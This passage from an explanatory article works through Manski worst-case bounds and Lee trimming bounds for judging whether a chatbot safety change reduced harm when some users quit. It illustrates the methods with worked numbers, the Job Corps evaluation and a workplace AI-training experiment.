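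App developers make a similar distinction. *How to Measure Your App* (2020), which draws on experiments at Snapchat, notes that analysts can record zero engagement for someone who did nothing in the app. But they can't record a zero for how long the camera took to create an image if that person never used the camera, because a zero would mean the camera was instantaneous.

When someone has quit a chatbot, the meaning of a blank in their data depends on the outcome being measured. If the outcome is the number of harmful conversations they had with the chatbot last week, the value is zero. If it is whether the chatbot's replies harmed them last week, the value is undefined because there were no replies, so an entry of "no harm" should not be treated as evidence that the replies were safe. If it is whether they came to any harm last week, the value exists but the company hasn't recorded it.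 Better data collection could fill in only this last blank.

### The effect on always-stayers

A company may want to know whether the new replies are safer for always-stayers, the people who would use the chatbot under either version. They suit this question because each of them would have conversations to judge under both versions. Lee's method targets always-stayers because they are the only group present among the stayers in both arms. From the arm that retained more users, it trims either the most or the least harm that the surplus stayers could account for. The two results are the bounds for the always-stayers.

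ICH calls such a group a principal stratum and gives the example of patients who could tolerate the test drug. It warns against confusing the stratum with the patients who actually stayed on treatment in each arm, because those who stayed may differ between arms. A company makes this mistake when it compares harm among active users and describes the result as the effect on people who stay.

This target leaves out everyone who isn't an always-stayer. Fang, Zhao and Li object that results for a principal stratum no longer apply to the full trial population. In the case where the change protected nobody, always-stayers make up 97.6% of all users but only 60% of the high-risk ones. A company could correctly report no effect on almost everyone even though 4,000 of its 10,000 high-risk users had left and it couldn't observe what happened to them. ICH suggests reporting the size of the stratum where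 possible, but for a safety test, the share of high-risk users who belong to it would matter more.

### Harm had nobody left

The test could also separate the chatbot's safety from its popularity by measuring how much harm each version would have done on the system if every assigned user had stayed. Young and colleagues call the medical version of this a direct effect. They show that estimating it requires assumptions no one can test, even in a randomised trial, because researchers randomise the treatment but not the events that take people away. One such assumption is that, among users who were alike on everything the company measured, those who left had the same future risk as those who stayed.

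The question is also vague until someone explains why the leavers would have stayed. ICH says the effect if all patients had continued is not well defined without a thorough account of the conditions under which they would have done so. For example, a Replika user who left when the app removed erotic role-play might have stayed if the company had paid them, perhaps sending one dull message a day. They might also have stayed if no rival app existed, or if the company had restored the role-play, which would undo the change under test. Each of these conditions implies a different amount of harm.

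Huang and colleagues prefer to split a treatment, in theory, into a part that affects only the events and a part that affects only survival. They then ask what the first part does while the second is held fixed. Such a split is conceivable for some safety changes. For example, if a new model gives safer advice in a colder tone, and only the tone makes people leave, the company could test the same advice in a warmer tone. The split works less well when the refusal that protects a user also drives the user away.

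Manski's worst-case bounds don't require the company to choose a scenario for how it would have kept the people who left. In any scenario, a leaver would either have come to harm or not, so the missing value is 0 or 1. Bounds that allow for both contain the long-run harm rate under any scenario that wouldn't change the outcomes of those who stayed anyway.

### Harm anywhere

If the aim is to protect people whether or not they keep using the chatbot, the test should measure harm anywhere. Under ICH's treatment policy strategy, researchers similarly use each patient's outcome whether or not the patient stopped the drug or switched to another, and they count whatever the patient did next as part of the policy of prescribing it.

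Random assignment identifies this effect without bounds if researchers measure the outcome for everyone. ICH separates stopping the treatment from withdrawing from the study, because a patient who stops taking the pills can still come in for tests. People who quit a chatbot usually do both at once, since the conversations were both the treatment and the company's only record of harm. But the company could survey everyone it assigned, including those who left.

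The answer would depend on what leavers do instead. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect on its users depends on the alternative it is compared with. He cites an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. So a lonely user who gives up a chatbot for YouTube might lose something, while one who calls a friend might not. A result may also go out of date. If the main rival adopts the same safeguards six months later, driving users to it does less damage.

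A longer test can also make a real improvement look smaller. In another of the European Medicines Agency's simulations, a drug reduced events to 0.65 of the control rate while patients took it. Over two years, including the time after some patients stopped, the ratio was between 0.69 and 0.70, and the agency notes that longer follow-up would bring it closer to 1. The ratio for harm anywhere would similarly move toward 1 if most users in both arms eventually switched to other systems. The smaller difference would be accurate, since a change can do little for people who no longer use the chatbot, but it would be a poor measure of how safe the replies were.

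Without follow-up, the company has to use worst-case bounds here too, and stayers' outcomes can be missing as well as leavers'. Someone who still uses the chatbot every day may also use a rival, or may be harmed in a way that never appears in a conversation. The usual calculation treats stayers' outcomes as known, so it covers harm anywhere only if all harm to stayers shows up on the tested system. If the company won't assume that, then in the running example it knows the outcomes of only 1,200 control users per million, and the other 998,800 are missing.

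## What can be said without assumptions about the people who left?

A company that can't follow up the people who left still knows how many left and that each of them either came to harm or didn't. Manski's worst-case bounds use only those two facts about them. The company gets the lowest possible harm rate by counting every leaver as unharmed, and the highest by counting every leaver as harmed.

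In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988, published in a journal in 1989), Manski proposed this for samples with missing outcomes. He applied the idea to comparisons between treatments in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Lee credits Joel Horowitz and Manski (2000) with the general framework for experiments with missing data.

### The derivation

Let H be 1 if a user comes to harm anywhere and 0 if not, and let S be 1 for a stayer and 0 for a leaver. Within one arm, the law of total probability splits the harm rate into a part for stayers and a part for leavers:

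P(H = 1) = P(H = 1 | S = 1) × P(S = 1) + P(H = 1 | S = 0) × P(S = 0)

The vertical bar means "among users with", so P(H = 1 | S = 1) is the harm rate among stayers. The company knows that rate, the share who stayed and the share who left. It doesn't know the harm rate among leavers, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in 0 and then 1 gives the bounds:

P(H = 1 | S = 1) × P(S = 1) ≤ P(H = 1) ≤ P(H = 1 | S = 1) × P(S = 1) + P(S = 0)

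The upper and lower bounds differ by P(S = 0), the share of users who left, regardless of how much harm the stayers suffered.

Manski's example was a study of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, 20% of the 106 did, and if all of them had one, 59% did. The researchers found 14 of the 31 women, and 3 of those 14 had a home, so the range for women was 10% to 65%.

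The difference between two groups' rates is smallest when the first group's rate is as low as possible and the second's is as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case. The range of possible differences is therefore as wide as the two groups' ranges added together. In Minneapolis, the men's rate minus the women's could have been anywhere from −45 to +50 percentage points, so the study could not show which sex was more likely to find a home.

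The method suits harm recorded as yes or no, because that outcome has a minimum and a maximum. The number of times a user comes to harm has no maximum, so a few leavers with enormous totals could raise the average without limit. Manski points out that researchers can still bound the share of people above any chosen threshold, such as the share of users harmed at least three times.

### The running example

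Suppose the company wants to know about harm anywhere, and assumes that its records capture all the harm that stayers suffer.

| | Control arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers known to be harmed, as a share of everyone assigned | 0.12% | 0.047% |
| Users who left | 20% | 22% |
| Lowest possible harm rate | 0.12% | 0.047% |
| Highest possible harm rate | 20.12% | 22.05% |

At best, the change lowered the rate from 20.12% to 0.047%, a fall of about 20.1 percentage points. At worst, it raised the rate from 0.12% to 22.05%, a rise of about 21.9 points. The range is 42 points wide, which is the 20% missing from one arm plus the 22% missing from the other. The recorded fall in harm, 0.073 points, is less than 1/500 of that width.

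Random assignment narrows the range considerably. Manski's 1990 analysis did not require it, and without it the outcome under each treatment is unknown for everyone who received the other one. With two treatments, those missing shares always add up to 100%, so the range for the effect on a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. In an A/B test, only the outcomes of people who left are missing, so a test that lost very few people could rule out an increase in harm. With the recorded harm in the running example, that would require fewer than 732 treated users per million to have left.

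Apart from sampling error, at least 1,200 control users and 468 treated users per million came to harm, whatever the company might learn about the leavers. This rules out a harm rate below one in a thousand under the current version. These minimums hold even if the records are incomplete, as long as the recorded harms are real. Without complete records, however, the maximum rate would be 100% in both arms, and the effect could be almost anything.

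### A cap on harm among leavers

Nobody thinks that every leaver comes to harm. The company could assume instead that the harm rate among leavers is no higher than some cap, M, in either arm. Manski's 1988 formula allows for tighter limits of this kind, and the range narrows in proportion. With M as a percentage, the effect in percentage points lies between

−0.0732 − 0.20M and −0.0732 + 0.22M.

| Cap on leavers' harm rate (M) | Lowest effect (points) | Highest effect (points) |
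|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.073 | −0.073 |
| 0.15% | −0.103 | −0.040 |
| 0.33% | −0.139 | −0.001 |
| 1% | −0.273 | +0.147 |
| 100% | −20.1 | +21.9 |

Setting the cap M to zero counts every leaver as unharmed, so it gives the same answer as harm per assigned user. The whole range stays below zero only if M is less than 0.0732% / 0.22, or about 0.33%, which is 2.2 times the harm rate among control stayers. Allowing for sampling error lowers this threshold to about 0.30%.

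Whether 0.33% is a safe assumption depends heavily on who left. It amounts to 732 harmed people among the treated arm's 220,000 leavers per million. If 20,000 of those leavers had the same harm rate as the people driven away in the first invented case, about 2.5%, they would account for 500 of the 732. The leavers' average would then reach the break-even figure if only 232 of the other 200,000 were harmed, a rate of 0.116%, which is lower than the rate among ordinary control stayers.

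The company could look for warning signs in the conversations people had before they left. If it estimated their risk from these signs at about 0.15%, a cap of 0.33% would allow for that risk to double. But a person's risk after leaving may fall if they give up chatbots altogether, or rise if they move to a less careful rival.

Chatbots can differ by more than a factor of two in how often they mishandle dangerous conversations, as two versions of GPT-5 did in the OpenAI tests described earlier. Harm probably varies less, because those conversations were unusually difficult and much of the harm has causes outside any chatbot. Even so, a company would need evidence about where its users go before it relied on a cap of twice the stayers' rate. It could get that evidence by contacting some of the leavers. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock,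 Gerber and colleagues, 2017) shows how to include such follow-up in worst-case bounds.

The break-even figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it is calculated with the capped harm rate for treated leavers and zero harm for control leavers. Many people in both groups would have left under either version and might have gone to the same rivals. If both groups of leavers had the same harm rate, the change would reduce harm as long as that rate was below about 3.7%. Assuming equal rates favors the change, though, because the treated leavers include the people it drove away.

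The company could publish the break-even figure without settling on a cap, and let readers judge whether the harm rate among leavers is likely to exceed it.

### Manski's case for reporting wide bounds

Manski treats credibility as a matter of degree and doubts that anyone can define it. He found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and vice versa. We can still rank some assumptions using his Law of Decreasing Credibility. For example, a cap of 1% is more credible than a cap of 0.33%, because anyone who accepts the lower cap must also accept the higher one, but we can't use the law to decide whether 0.33% is credible enough to act on.

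Manski argues for starting with the weakest assumptions partly because people who disagree about the stronger ones can still accept the result. A critic who thinks the departing users went somewhere dangerous and a manager who thinks they are fine can agree that at least 468 treated users per million came to harm. Manski also thinks scientists who want the public to trust their findings should be open about what they don't know.

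Many researchers prefer a single number even when it is poorly supported. Manski blames incentives, since journals and colleagues reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. He calls the temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". A company hoping to announce a 60% cut in harm would face the same temptation.

Manski also criticises researchers who replace a hard question with an easier one. Economists who can't credibly estimate a policy's effect on the people it is meant for often estimate its effect on a subgroup instead. He quotes the statistician John Tukey in response: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question". The criticism would apply to a company that set out to protect all its users and then reported results only for always-stayers, but not to one that wanted to know whether the new replies were safer for people who would use either version.

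### Choosing a version when the range includes zero

Lee considers worst-case bounds a useful benchmark but objects that they can include implausible effects. For Job Corps wages, the bounds ran from −0.75 to +0.80 on a logarithmic scale. In the chatbot example, the upper bound requires that every treated leaver is harmed and no control leaver is. Manski can reply that anyone who finds part of the range implausible can add an assumption and defend it, as the company does when it sets a cap.

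The company still has to choose a version, and some standard decision rules are little help. Statisticians usually discard a rule if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that, in the partially identified problems it covers, this test eliminates no rules. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, keeps the status quo in those problems whatever the data. It would also keep the current version in the running example, because the worst case is 20.12% of users harmed under that version and 22.05% under the changed one. The company would reject the change even if no treated stayer had been harmed, because 22% of treated users left, against 20% of control users.

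Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends minimax regret instead. Regret is the gap between how a choice turns out and how the best available choice would have turned out. Giving everyone the changed version risks a regret of 21.9 percentage points, and giving everyone the current version risks 20.1. Splitting the users reduces the largest possible regret. The share who should get the changed version is

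20.1 / (20.1 + 21.9) ≈ 48%.

With that split, the company's regret can't exceed about 10.5 points, whichever version turns out to be safer. Manski's formula does not account for sampling error, but *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) analyses small samples exactly and finds that minimax regret again calls for randomising.

So a wide range can guide a decision, but in this example the harm data hardly affect it. If the two arms had recorded the same amount of harm, the formula would have given the changed version to 47.6% of users. A 60% fall in recorded harm raises that share to only 47.8%, because it depends almost entirely on how many users left each arm. The harm data matter much more once the company can justify a cap. With a cap of 1%, about 65% of users should get the changed version, and with a cap of 0.33% or below, all of them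 should.

Manski reports that deliberately giving similar people different treatments is controversial. He responds that everyone starts with the same chance of receiving each treatment, though he accepts that the treatments they receive differ. He adds that splitting a population creates a randomised experiment, so a planner can learn from the results and adjust the share of people given each treatment. A chatbot company would learn much less from continuing its A/B test if it still had no information about the people who left.

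## How does Lee trimming work?

Manski's bounds are wide because they allow for anything from no harm to universal harm among everyone who left. Lee's method allows for that range only among a much smaller group, because it covers only always-stayers and assumes monotonicity, meaning that the change can cause some users to stay or some to leave, but not both. Lee set out the procedure in 2002, in *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes*, before publishing the full Job Corps analysis.

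### The steps

In this invented example, a company assigns 10,000 users to each arm of a test. As in the running example, 80% of control users and 78% of treated users stay, but here the harm is a common one, such as losing sleep to late-night conversations. It affects 10% of control stayers (800 of 8,000) and 4% of treated stayers (312 of 7,800), so the raw difference is −6 percentage points.

Lee trimming relies on random assignment, which makes each of the four groups of users the same share of both arms, apart from chance. A company could lose this balance without noticing if, out of caution, it gave the change to half of its adult users but only a tenth of its teenagers. Teenagers would then make up a larger share of the control arm, and the arms would differ before anyone left. Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom (2026), in *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, show that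 Lee's standard bounds are invalid when the chance of treatment varies between groups in this way. They correct the problem by weighting people according to that chance.

Lee trimming also requires monotonicity. Since fewer treated users stayed, the company assumes that the change drove some people away and caused nobody to stay who would otherwise have left. In symbols, S(1) ≤ S(0) for every user. This assumption doesn't limit how many people left, who they were or how much harm they suffered. But random assignment doesn't guarantee it, as Ferman and colleagues stress, so the company has to defend it with what it knows about its users.

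Lee points out that nearly all the models economists use for missing outcomes already include this assumption. In these models, each person has an underlying tendency to appear in the data, and the treatment can shift it in only one direction, the same for everyone. The assumption could still be false, and people have reacted to flattery in opposite ways, which is a reason to doubt it for chatbots.

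If the change kept nobody, all 7,800 treated stayers are always-stayers. The control arm must also contain about 7,800 always-stayers, because the company assigned users at random. Its other 200 stayers are people the change would have driven away. Tauchmann, in a paper on computing the bounds with the statistics program Stata, calls such a surplus "excess observations". The trimming share is the surplus divided by all the stayers in that arm:

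p = (P0 − P1) / P0 = (0.80 − 0.78) / 0.80 = 0.025

Here P0 and P1 are the shares of control and treated users who stayed. They differ by 2 percentage points, but the trimming share is 2.5% because the company trims from the 8,000 users who stayed, not from all 10,000 it assigned.

The company can't tell which 200 control stayers to remove, so it tries the two extremes. If all 200 were harmed, 600 harmed people remain among 7,800, a rate of 7.7%. If none were, 800 remain, a rate of 10.3%. The harm rate among always-stayers under the current version must lie between these two rates.

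Finally, the company subtracts each figure from the treated arm's 4%, which needs no trimming. The effect on always-stayers lies between −6.3 and −3.7 percentage points. So the change reduced harm among always-stayers, whichever 200 people it would have driven away.

For an outcome with many possible values, such as hours of sleep, the company would rank the control stayers from highest to lowest. It would cut the top 2.5% and average the rest, then put those people back, cut the bottom 2.5%, and average again.

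Manski's bounds for the same data run from −24.9 to +17.1 points. They differ from Lee's partly because Lee trimming assumes monotonicity, and partly because Manski's bounds cover everyone the company assigned, not just the subgroup Lee's bounds cover.

### The formula for a yes-or-no outcome

Let h be the harm rate among all stayers in the arm the company trims. That arm mixes two groups, always-stayers, with a harm rate of a, and excess stayers, with a harm rate of m. The excess stayers make up a share p of the mixture, so

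h = (1 − p) × a + p × m

and therefore

a = (h − p × m) / (1 − p)

The company knows h and p but not m, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting m to 1 gives the lowest value of a, (h − p) / (1 − p), and setting it to 0 gives the highest, h / (1 − p). Since a rate can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, the full statement is

max(0, (h − p) / (1 − p)) ≤ a ≤ min(1, h / (1 − p))

where "max" means the larger of the two values and "min" the smaller. Samii, Wang and Zhou, in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, give an equivalent formula in different symbols.

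The range is p / (1 − p) wide, however common the harm, unless it reaches the limits of 0 or 1. In the example, that is about 2.6 points. Removing 200 harmed people lowers the control rate by 2.3 points, whereas removing 200 unharmed people raises it by only 0.26 points, because most stayers are unharmed. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the benefit is smaller than it looks. When h is smaller than p, as in the running example, the company could trim away every harmed control stayer, so the lower end of the range is 0.

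David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, works through a similar case in Development Impact's *Lee Bounds in Practice, Part 2*. His control group has 392 members, of whom 109 answered yes and 119 answered no to a question such as whether a firm is operating. The treated group lost 2.2 percentage points more of its members, so the control group has a surplus of 0.022 × 392, or about 9 members.

McKenzie trims the control group by reweighting answers instead of deleting people. For one bound he gives the 109 yes answers less weight, so that they count as 100, and for the other he gives the 119 no answers less weight, so that they count as 110. This changes the control group's rate from 47.8% to 45.7% for the first bound and 49.8% for the second. Deleting nine people with the same answer would produce the same two rates. But if the analysis also used other facts about each firm, deletion would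 make the result depend on which nine the researcher happened to delete, while reweighting would not.

### When the change keeps people

Some safety changes, such as removing needy goodbyes from a companion app, might keep users who would otherwise have left. The company then assumes that the change drove nobody away and trims the treated arm. Lee writes his main formulas for this case because Job Corps eventually raised the share of people with jobs, and so the share whose wages he could observe.

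| | The change drives people away | The change keeps people |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | S(1) ≤ S(0) for every user | S(1) ≥ S(0) for every user |
| Arm whose stayers are all always-stayers | Treated | Control |
| Arm the company trims | Control | Treated |
| Trimming share (p) | (P0 − P1) / P0 | (P1 − P0) / P1 |
| To find the largest fall in harm, remove | Unharmed control stayers | Harmed treated stayers |
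| To find the smallest fall in harm, remove | Harmed control stayers | Unharmed treated stayers |
| Effect with harm rates of 10% (control) and 4% (treated), and p = 2.5% | −6.3 to −3.7 points | −8.5 to −5.9 points |

The last row uses the same harm rates in both columns, but the second range is more favourable. When a change keeps people who would have left under the current version, some of the harmed treated stayers may be among them, and removing them lowers the change's estimated harm rate for always-stayers.

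A company may not know whether its change will make users more or less likely to stay. Lee allows it to assume only that the change affects everyone in the same direction, and to infer that direction from which arm retains more users. If the two arms retain almost equal shares, chance could lead the company to trim the wrong arm, so he advises also reporting the untrimmed difference. Large tests rarely have this problem. With a million users per arm, a trimming share of 2.5% has a standard error of only about 0.07 percentage points.

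If the company tests several versions, it has to trim separately for each comparison. Development Impact recommends trimming the control arm when a version loses more users than the control arm does, and trimming the treated arm when it loses fewer. Comparing two new versions directly can require much less trimming. In McKenzie's example, 60% of the control group responded, compared with 82% and 85% of two treated groups. Comparing either treated group with the control group means trimming the equivalent of 22 or 25 percentage points, while comparing the treated groups with each other means trimming only 3.

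### Why nobody can tighten the bounds without more information

Economists call bounds sharp when the same data and assumptions can't justify a narrower range. The bounds in the sleep example are sharp. Suppose 50 of the 200 excess control stayers came to harm. Then 750 of the 7,800 always-stayers in the control arm did too, which is 9.6%, and the effect is −5.6 points. The company would see the same data, 800 harmed people among 8,000 stayers, if that number were 0, 120 or 200 instead of 50. It can't rule out any of those numbers, so it can't rule out any of the effects they imply.

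Lee proves the general result in much the same way. For any effect inside the range, he builds a possible set of wages for the always-employed from some high earners and some low earners, and assigns the remaining earners to the excess group. The two groups together reproduce the wages in the data, so the data can't rule out that effect.

He also gives an example of a looser bound, from Alan Krueger and Diane Whitmore's study of whether small school classes in Tennessee raised pupils' later scores on college entrance tests. Not every pupil took a test, and small classes led more pupils to take one. One of the study's upper bounds amounts to assuming that these extra pupils scored zero. Trimming assumes only that they had the lowest scores in the small-class group, so its upper bound can't be higher and will usually be lower. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two calculations normally agree, because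 many people's outcome is zero.

### Why the bounds cover only always-stayers

In the example, the bounds describe 7,800 of every 10,000 users. Another 200 would leave only because of the change, and the company never sees what would happen to them under the changed version. The remaining 2,000 would leave under either version. Lee notes that a researcher could state a range even for people like these without any data, but it would run from the worst possible effect to the best.

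Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes*, instead estimate the effect on the whole study population, using outcomes recorded before the treatment began. Their method doesn't require monotonicity, but it does require assumptions about how people's outcomes change over time. For yes-or-no outcomes, it too gives only a range.

Always-stayers are a practically meaningful group for a company deciding whether to launch a change that drives people away, because they are the people who would still be using the chatbot after the launch. If the change instead keeps people, always-stayers are the users who would have stayed without the change, and the bounds leave out those who stayed because of it.

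### Job Corps

Job Corps trains people aged 16 to 24 from low-income households. Most of them live at a training centre, where they can expect about 440 hours of academic teaching and 700 hours of vocational training over an average of 30 weeks. The US Department of Labor paid for a randomised evaluation of the programme. Between November 1994 and December 1995, 80,883 eligible people applied for the first time. The evaluators barred a random 5,977 of them from enrolling for three years and let the others enrol. They interviewed the 5,977 and a random 9,409 of the others after 12, 30 and 48 months.

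Attendance was voluntary, so the study measures the effect of being allowed to enrol. Lee's sample of people with complete records has 3,599 in the control group and 5,546 in the treated group. He compared the logarithms of their hourly wages, where a difference of 0.01 means about 1%.

In week 208, four years after assignment, 56.6% of the control group and 60.7% of the treated group had jobs. The trimming share was therefore 6.8% of the treated group's workers. The raw difference in wages was 0.034. Cutting the lowest-paid 6.8% of treated workers raised it to 0.093, and cutting the highest-paid 6.8% lowered it to −0.019.

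The worst-case range runs from −0.75 to 0.80, which allows for anything from roughly halving wages to more than doubling them. It is about 14 times as wide as Lee's range. Using information about applicants' backgrounds narrowed Lee's range only slightly, to between −0.012 and 0.089.

Zero is inside that range, but Lee still concludes that the programme improved people's skills. Training left people less time to gain work experience, and he estimates that if it had taught them nothing useful, the lost experience would have left their wages about 0.058 lower after four years. The estimate assumes that wages grow by 8% a year and that the treated group spent an extra 0.72 of a school year in education and training. The bounds exclude a fall of 0.058 even after he allows for sampling error. The argument is persuasive if the 8% is about right, but slower wage growth would imply a smaller loss,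 which the bounds might not exclude.

He also doubts that the truth lies near the lower end. That end requires the people who had jobs only because of the programme to be its best-paid workers, whereas economic theory suggests that people only just drawn into work tend to earn the least. In a safety test, similar reasoning would often favour the end where the change reduces harm less. If high-risk users are the most likely to leave, then the 200 excess control stayers in the sleep example include more than their share of harmed people, and the true fall in harm is smaller than the raw 6 points.

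The results for other weeks show how strongly the width depends on the trimming share.

| Week | Control group with jobs | Treated group with jobs | Arm trimmed | Trimming share | Raw difference in log wages | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 42.2% | 34.2% | Control | 18.9% | 0.022 | −0.074 to 0.127 |
| 90 | 46.0% | 46.0% | Treated | 0.03% | 0.043 | 0.042 to 0.043 |
| 135 | 51.7% | 54.5% | Treated | 5.1% | 0.028 | −0.016 to 0.076 |
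| 180 | 54.0% | 58.3% | Treated | 7.2% | 0.026 | −0.033 to 0.087 |
| 208 | 56.6% | 60.7% | Treated | 6.8% | 0.034 | −0.019 to 0.093 |

At week 45, the programme had lowered the share of people with jobs, presumably because many were still in training or had only just finished, so Lee trimmed the control group. This case resembles a test of a safety change that drives people away.

In week 90, wages were missing for about 54% of the sample, yet the bounds on the wage gain were 4.2% and 4.3%. Missing wages don't widen Lee's bounds if both groups are missing the same share. Under monotonicity, equal employment rates mean that the programme changed nobody's employment, so the workers in the two groups were comparable.

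The narrowest result in the table is therefore the one that relies most on monotonicity. By week 90 the programme's effect on employment was turning from negative to positive, and equal employment rates could also mean that it was keeping some people out of work while helping as many others into it. Lee found no significant differences between the backgrounds of the workers in the two groups, but Samii and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and concluded that monotonicity did not hold.

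The 4.2% to 4.3% range also leaves out sampling error. Lee's 95% confidence interval, which includes it, runs from −0.4% to 9.2%. Some of that uncertainty comes from having to estimate the trimming share. In week 208, estimating the share added more to the standard error of the trimmed wage averages than the variation in wages did.

### A field experiment on working with AI

A recent experiment shows how trimming can affect a yes-or-no result when many people are missing. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) report a study by Microsoft researchers of 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers randomised the employees in pairs, and everyone could use Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. For one task, each person wrote a plan for responding to concerns about AI, such as its effect on jobs. Beforehand, the treated group had training that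 presented AI as a "thought partner", while the control group had a standard lesson on Copilot's features.

Only 123 of the 194 people in the control group and 87 of the 194 in the treated group handed in a document. A language model graded the documents and gave a perfect score to 76 of the 123 from the control group (61.8%) and 67 of the 87 from the treated group (77.0%), a difference of 15 percentage points in favour of the new training.

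The control group had 36 more documents than the treated group, so the trimming share is 36 / 123, or 29.3%. If all 36 extra documents had perfect scores, removing them leaves 40 perfect documents out of 87, or 46.0%, and the training raised the rate of perfect scores by 31 percentage points. If none of them did, removing them leaves 76 out of 87, or 87.4%, and the training lowered the rate by 10 points. The apparent effect of +15 points therefore becomes a range from −10 to +31 points. The treated group would have needed at least 77 perfect documents out of 87, instead of 67, for the whole range to be above zero.

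An earlier task on the same day had a clearer result. Each pair wrote a plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Treated pairs had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript, while control pairs worked however they liked. In the control group, 93 of 97 pairs produced a document, compared with 71 of 97 in the treated group. The treated documents scored 4.96 points lower on a 22-point scale. After trimming 23.7% of the control documents, Farach and colleagues put the effect between −7.01 and −3.34. The trimming share was almost as large as in the other task, but the raw effect was much larger, at 0.81 standard deviations rather than about a third of one.

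Trimming deals only with missing documents, and this experiment had other problems. The control group worked in the morning and the treated group in the afternoon, so the time of day may explain part of either result. The researchers chose a perfect score as the cut-off for the individual task after seeing that 68% of documents had reached it. They also decided to calculate Lee bounds only after seeing how many documents were missing.

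They also have more confidence in monotonicity for the pair task, where the compulsory call made it harder to finish on time. They call the assumption "less clear-cut" for the individual task. Some treated people may have been too tired or frustrated after the first task to write a second document, while others may have written one only because the training had encouraged them. If both happened, even the range from −0.10 to +0.31 could be too narrow.

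## What happens to the bounds when harm is rare?

In the sleep example, the harm was common enough, affecting 10% of control stayers, for Lee trimming to show that the change reduced it. The harms that safety teams worry about most are much rarer. For a rare harm with the same retention figures and the same 60% fall among stayers, Lee trimming can't determine even the direction of the effect.

### The running example

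The trimming share is 2.5%, as in the sleep example, but only 0.15% of control stayers and 0.06% of treated stayers come to harm. With a million users assigned to each arm, 1,200 of the 800,000 control stayers are harmed. If the change made nobody stay who would otherwise have left, it would have driven away 20,000 of those control stayers.

If none of the 20,000 came to harm, all 1,200 cases are among the 780,000 always-stayers, a rate of 0.154%. But the 20,000 could include all 1,200 cases, which would make the always-stayers' rate zero. Subtracting each rate from the treated arm's 0.06% puts the effect between −0.094 and +0.060 percentage points. The change may have cut harm among always-stayers by 61%, or caused all the harm they suffered in the treated arm.

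The upper end of that range is the treated arm's harm rate, so it would be +0.060 whether the control arm had recorded 12 harmed users or 12,000.

Development Impact's *Lee Bounds in Practice* describes a case of this kind from David McKenzie's study of a business plan competition. Attrition was 11.8 percentage points higher in the control group than in the treated group, so he had to trim 33 treated firms. One bound required him to remove firms that had closed, but only 11 treated firms had. He removed those 11 and 22 that were still open, which left no closures in the treated group.

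Applied economists often complain that Lee bounds are too wide to be useful, and *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) collects several such complaints. The Lee range in the running example is 0.15 points wide, compared with 42 points for Manski's worst-case range, but it is still too wide to confirm the 0.09-point fall the company is looking for.

When a range includes both positive and negative effects, McKenzie recommends asking what would have to be true at each end. In his example, a welfare programme seemed to reduce homelessness, but one Lee bound allowed for an increase. That bound might require that the extra people missing from the control group all had housing. If few people in the control group had housing, and those who did were easier to find, researchers could reasonably treat that bound as unlikely.

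A chatbot company can't dismiss the unfavourable end of the bounds so easily, because high-risk users may well be the ones who leave. It can only calculate how strong that pattern would have to be for the true effect to be zero. Of the 20,000 people driven away, 732 (3.7%) would have to be harmed under the current version, about 24 times the average rate for control stayers.

Suppose, as in the first invented case, that 1% of control stayers are high-risk and 15% of those come to harm. To account for the 732, the change would have to drive away 61% of the high-risk users and only about 2% of the others. A slightly colder tone probably wouldn't do that, but removing a feature that high-risk users came for might. If the change drove away 40% of the high-risk users, as in the first case, harm among always-stayers would still have fallen, but by much less than in the raw figures.

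### How small the retention gap must be

The company can be sure that harm fell among always-stayers only if the treated arm's harm rate, h1, is below the lowest possible rate for always-stayers under the current version. With h0 for the harm rate among control stayers, the trimming formula gives

h1 < (h0 − p) / (1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p and collecting the terms in p gives

p < (h0 − h1) / (1 − h1)

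When harm is rare, 1 − h1 is nearly 1, so the trimming share must be smaller than the absolute fall in the harm rate. In the running example the limit is 0.09%, and the actual share of 2.5% is about 28 times that. With 80% of control users staying, the limit allows a retention gap of only about 0.07 percentage points.

In numbers of people, the same condition is that the extra departures must be fewer than the drop in harmed users on the system. Here there are 20,000 extra departures per million users and 732 fewer harmed users, so the condition is not met.

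The table applies the condition to a 60% fall in harm among stayers when 80% of control users stay.

| Control stayers harmed | Treated stayers harmed | Largest trimming share that shows a reduction | Largest retention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6.25% | 5.0 points |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.60% | 0.48 points |
| 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.07 points |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.006% | 0.005 points |

With a retention gap of 2 points, a 60% fall would be enough only for a harm that affected more than about 4% of control stayers. Making the change more effective doesn't help much, because even if no treated stayer came to harm, the largest allowable gap in the running example would be 0.12 points.

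Real changes can easily exceed these limits. In Kalra's social media experiment, the treated arm lost only 0.6 percentage points more users than the control arm, but the trimming share was about seven times the 0.09% limit. The new reply-choosing models on Chai produced trimming shares of 11% to 23%, though they did so by keeping more users.

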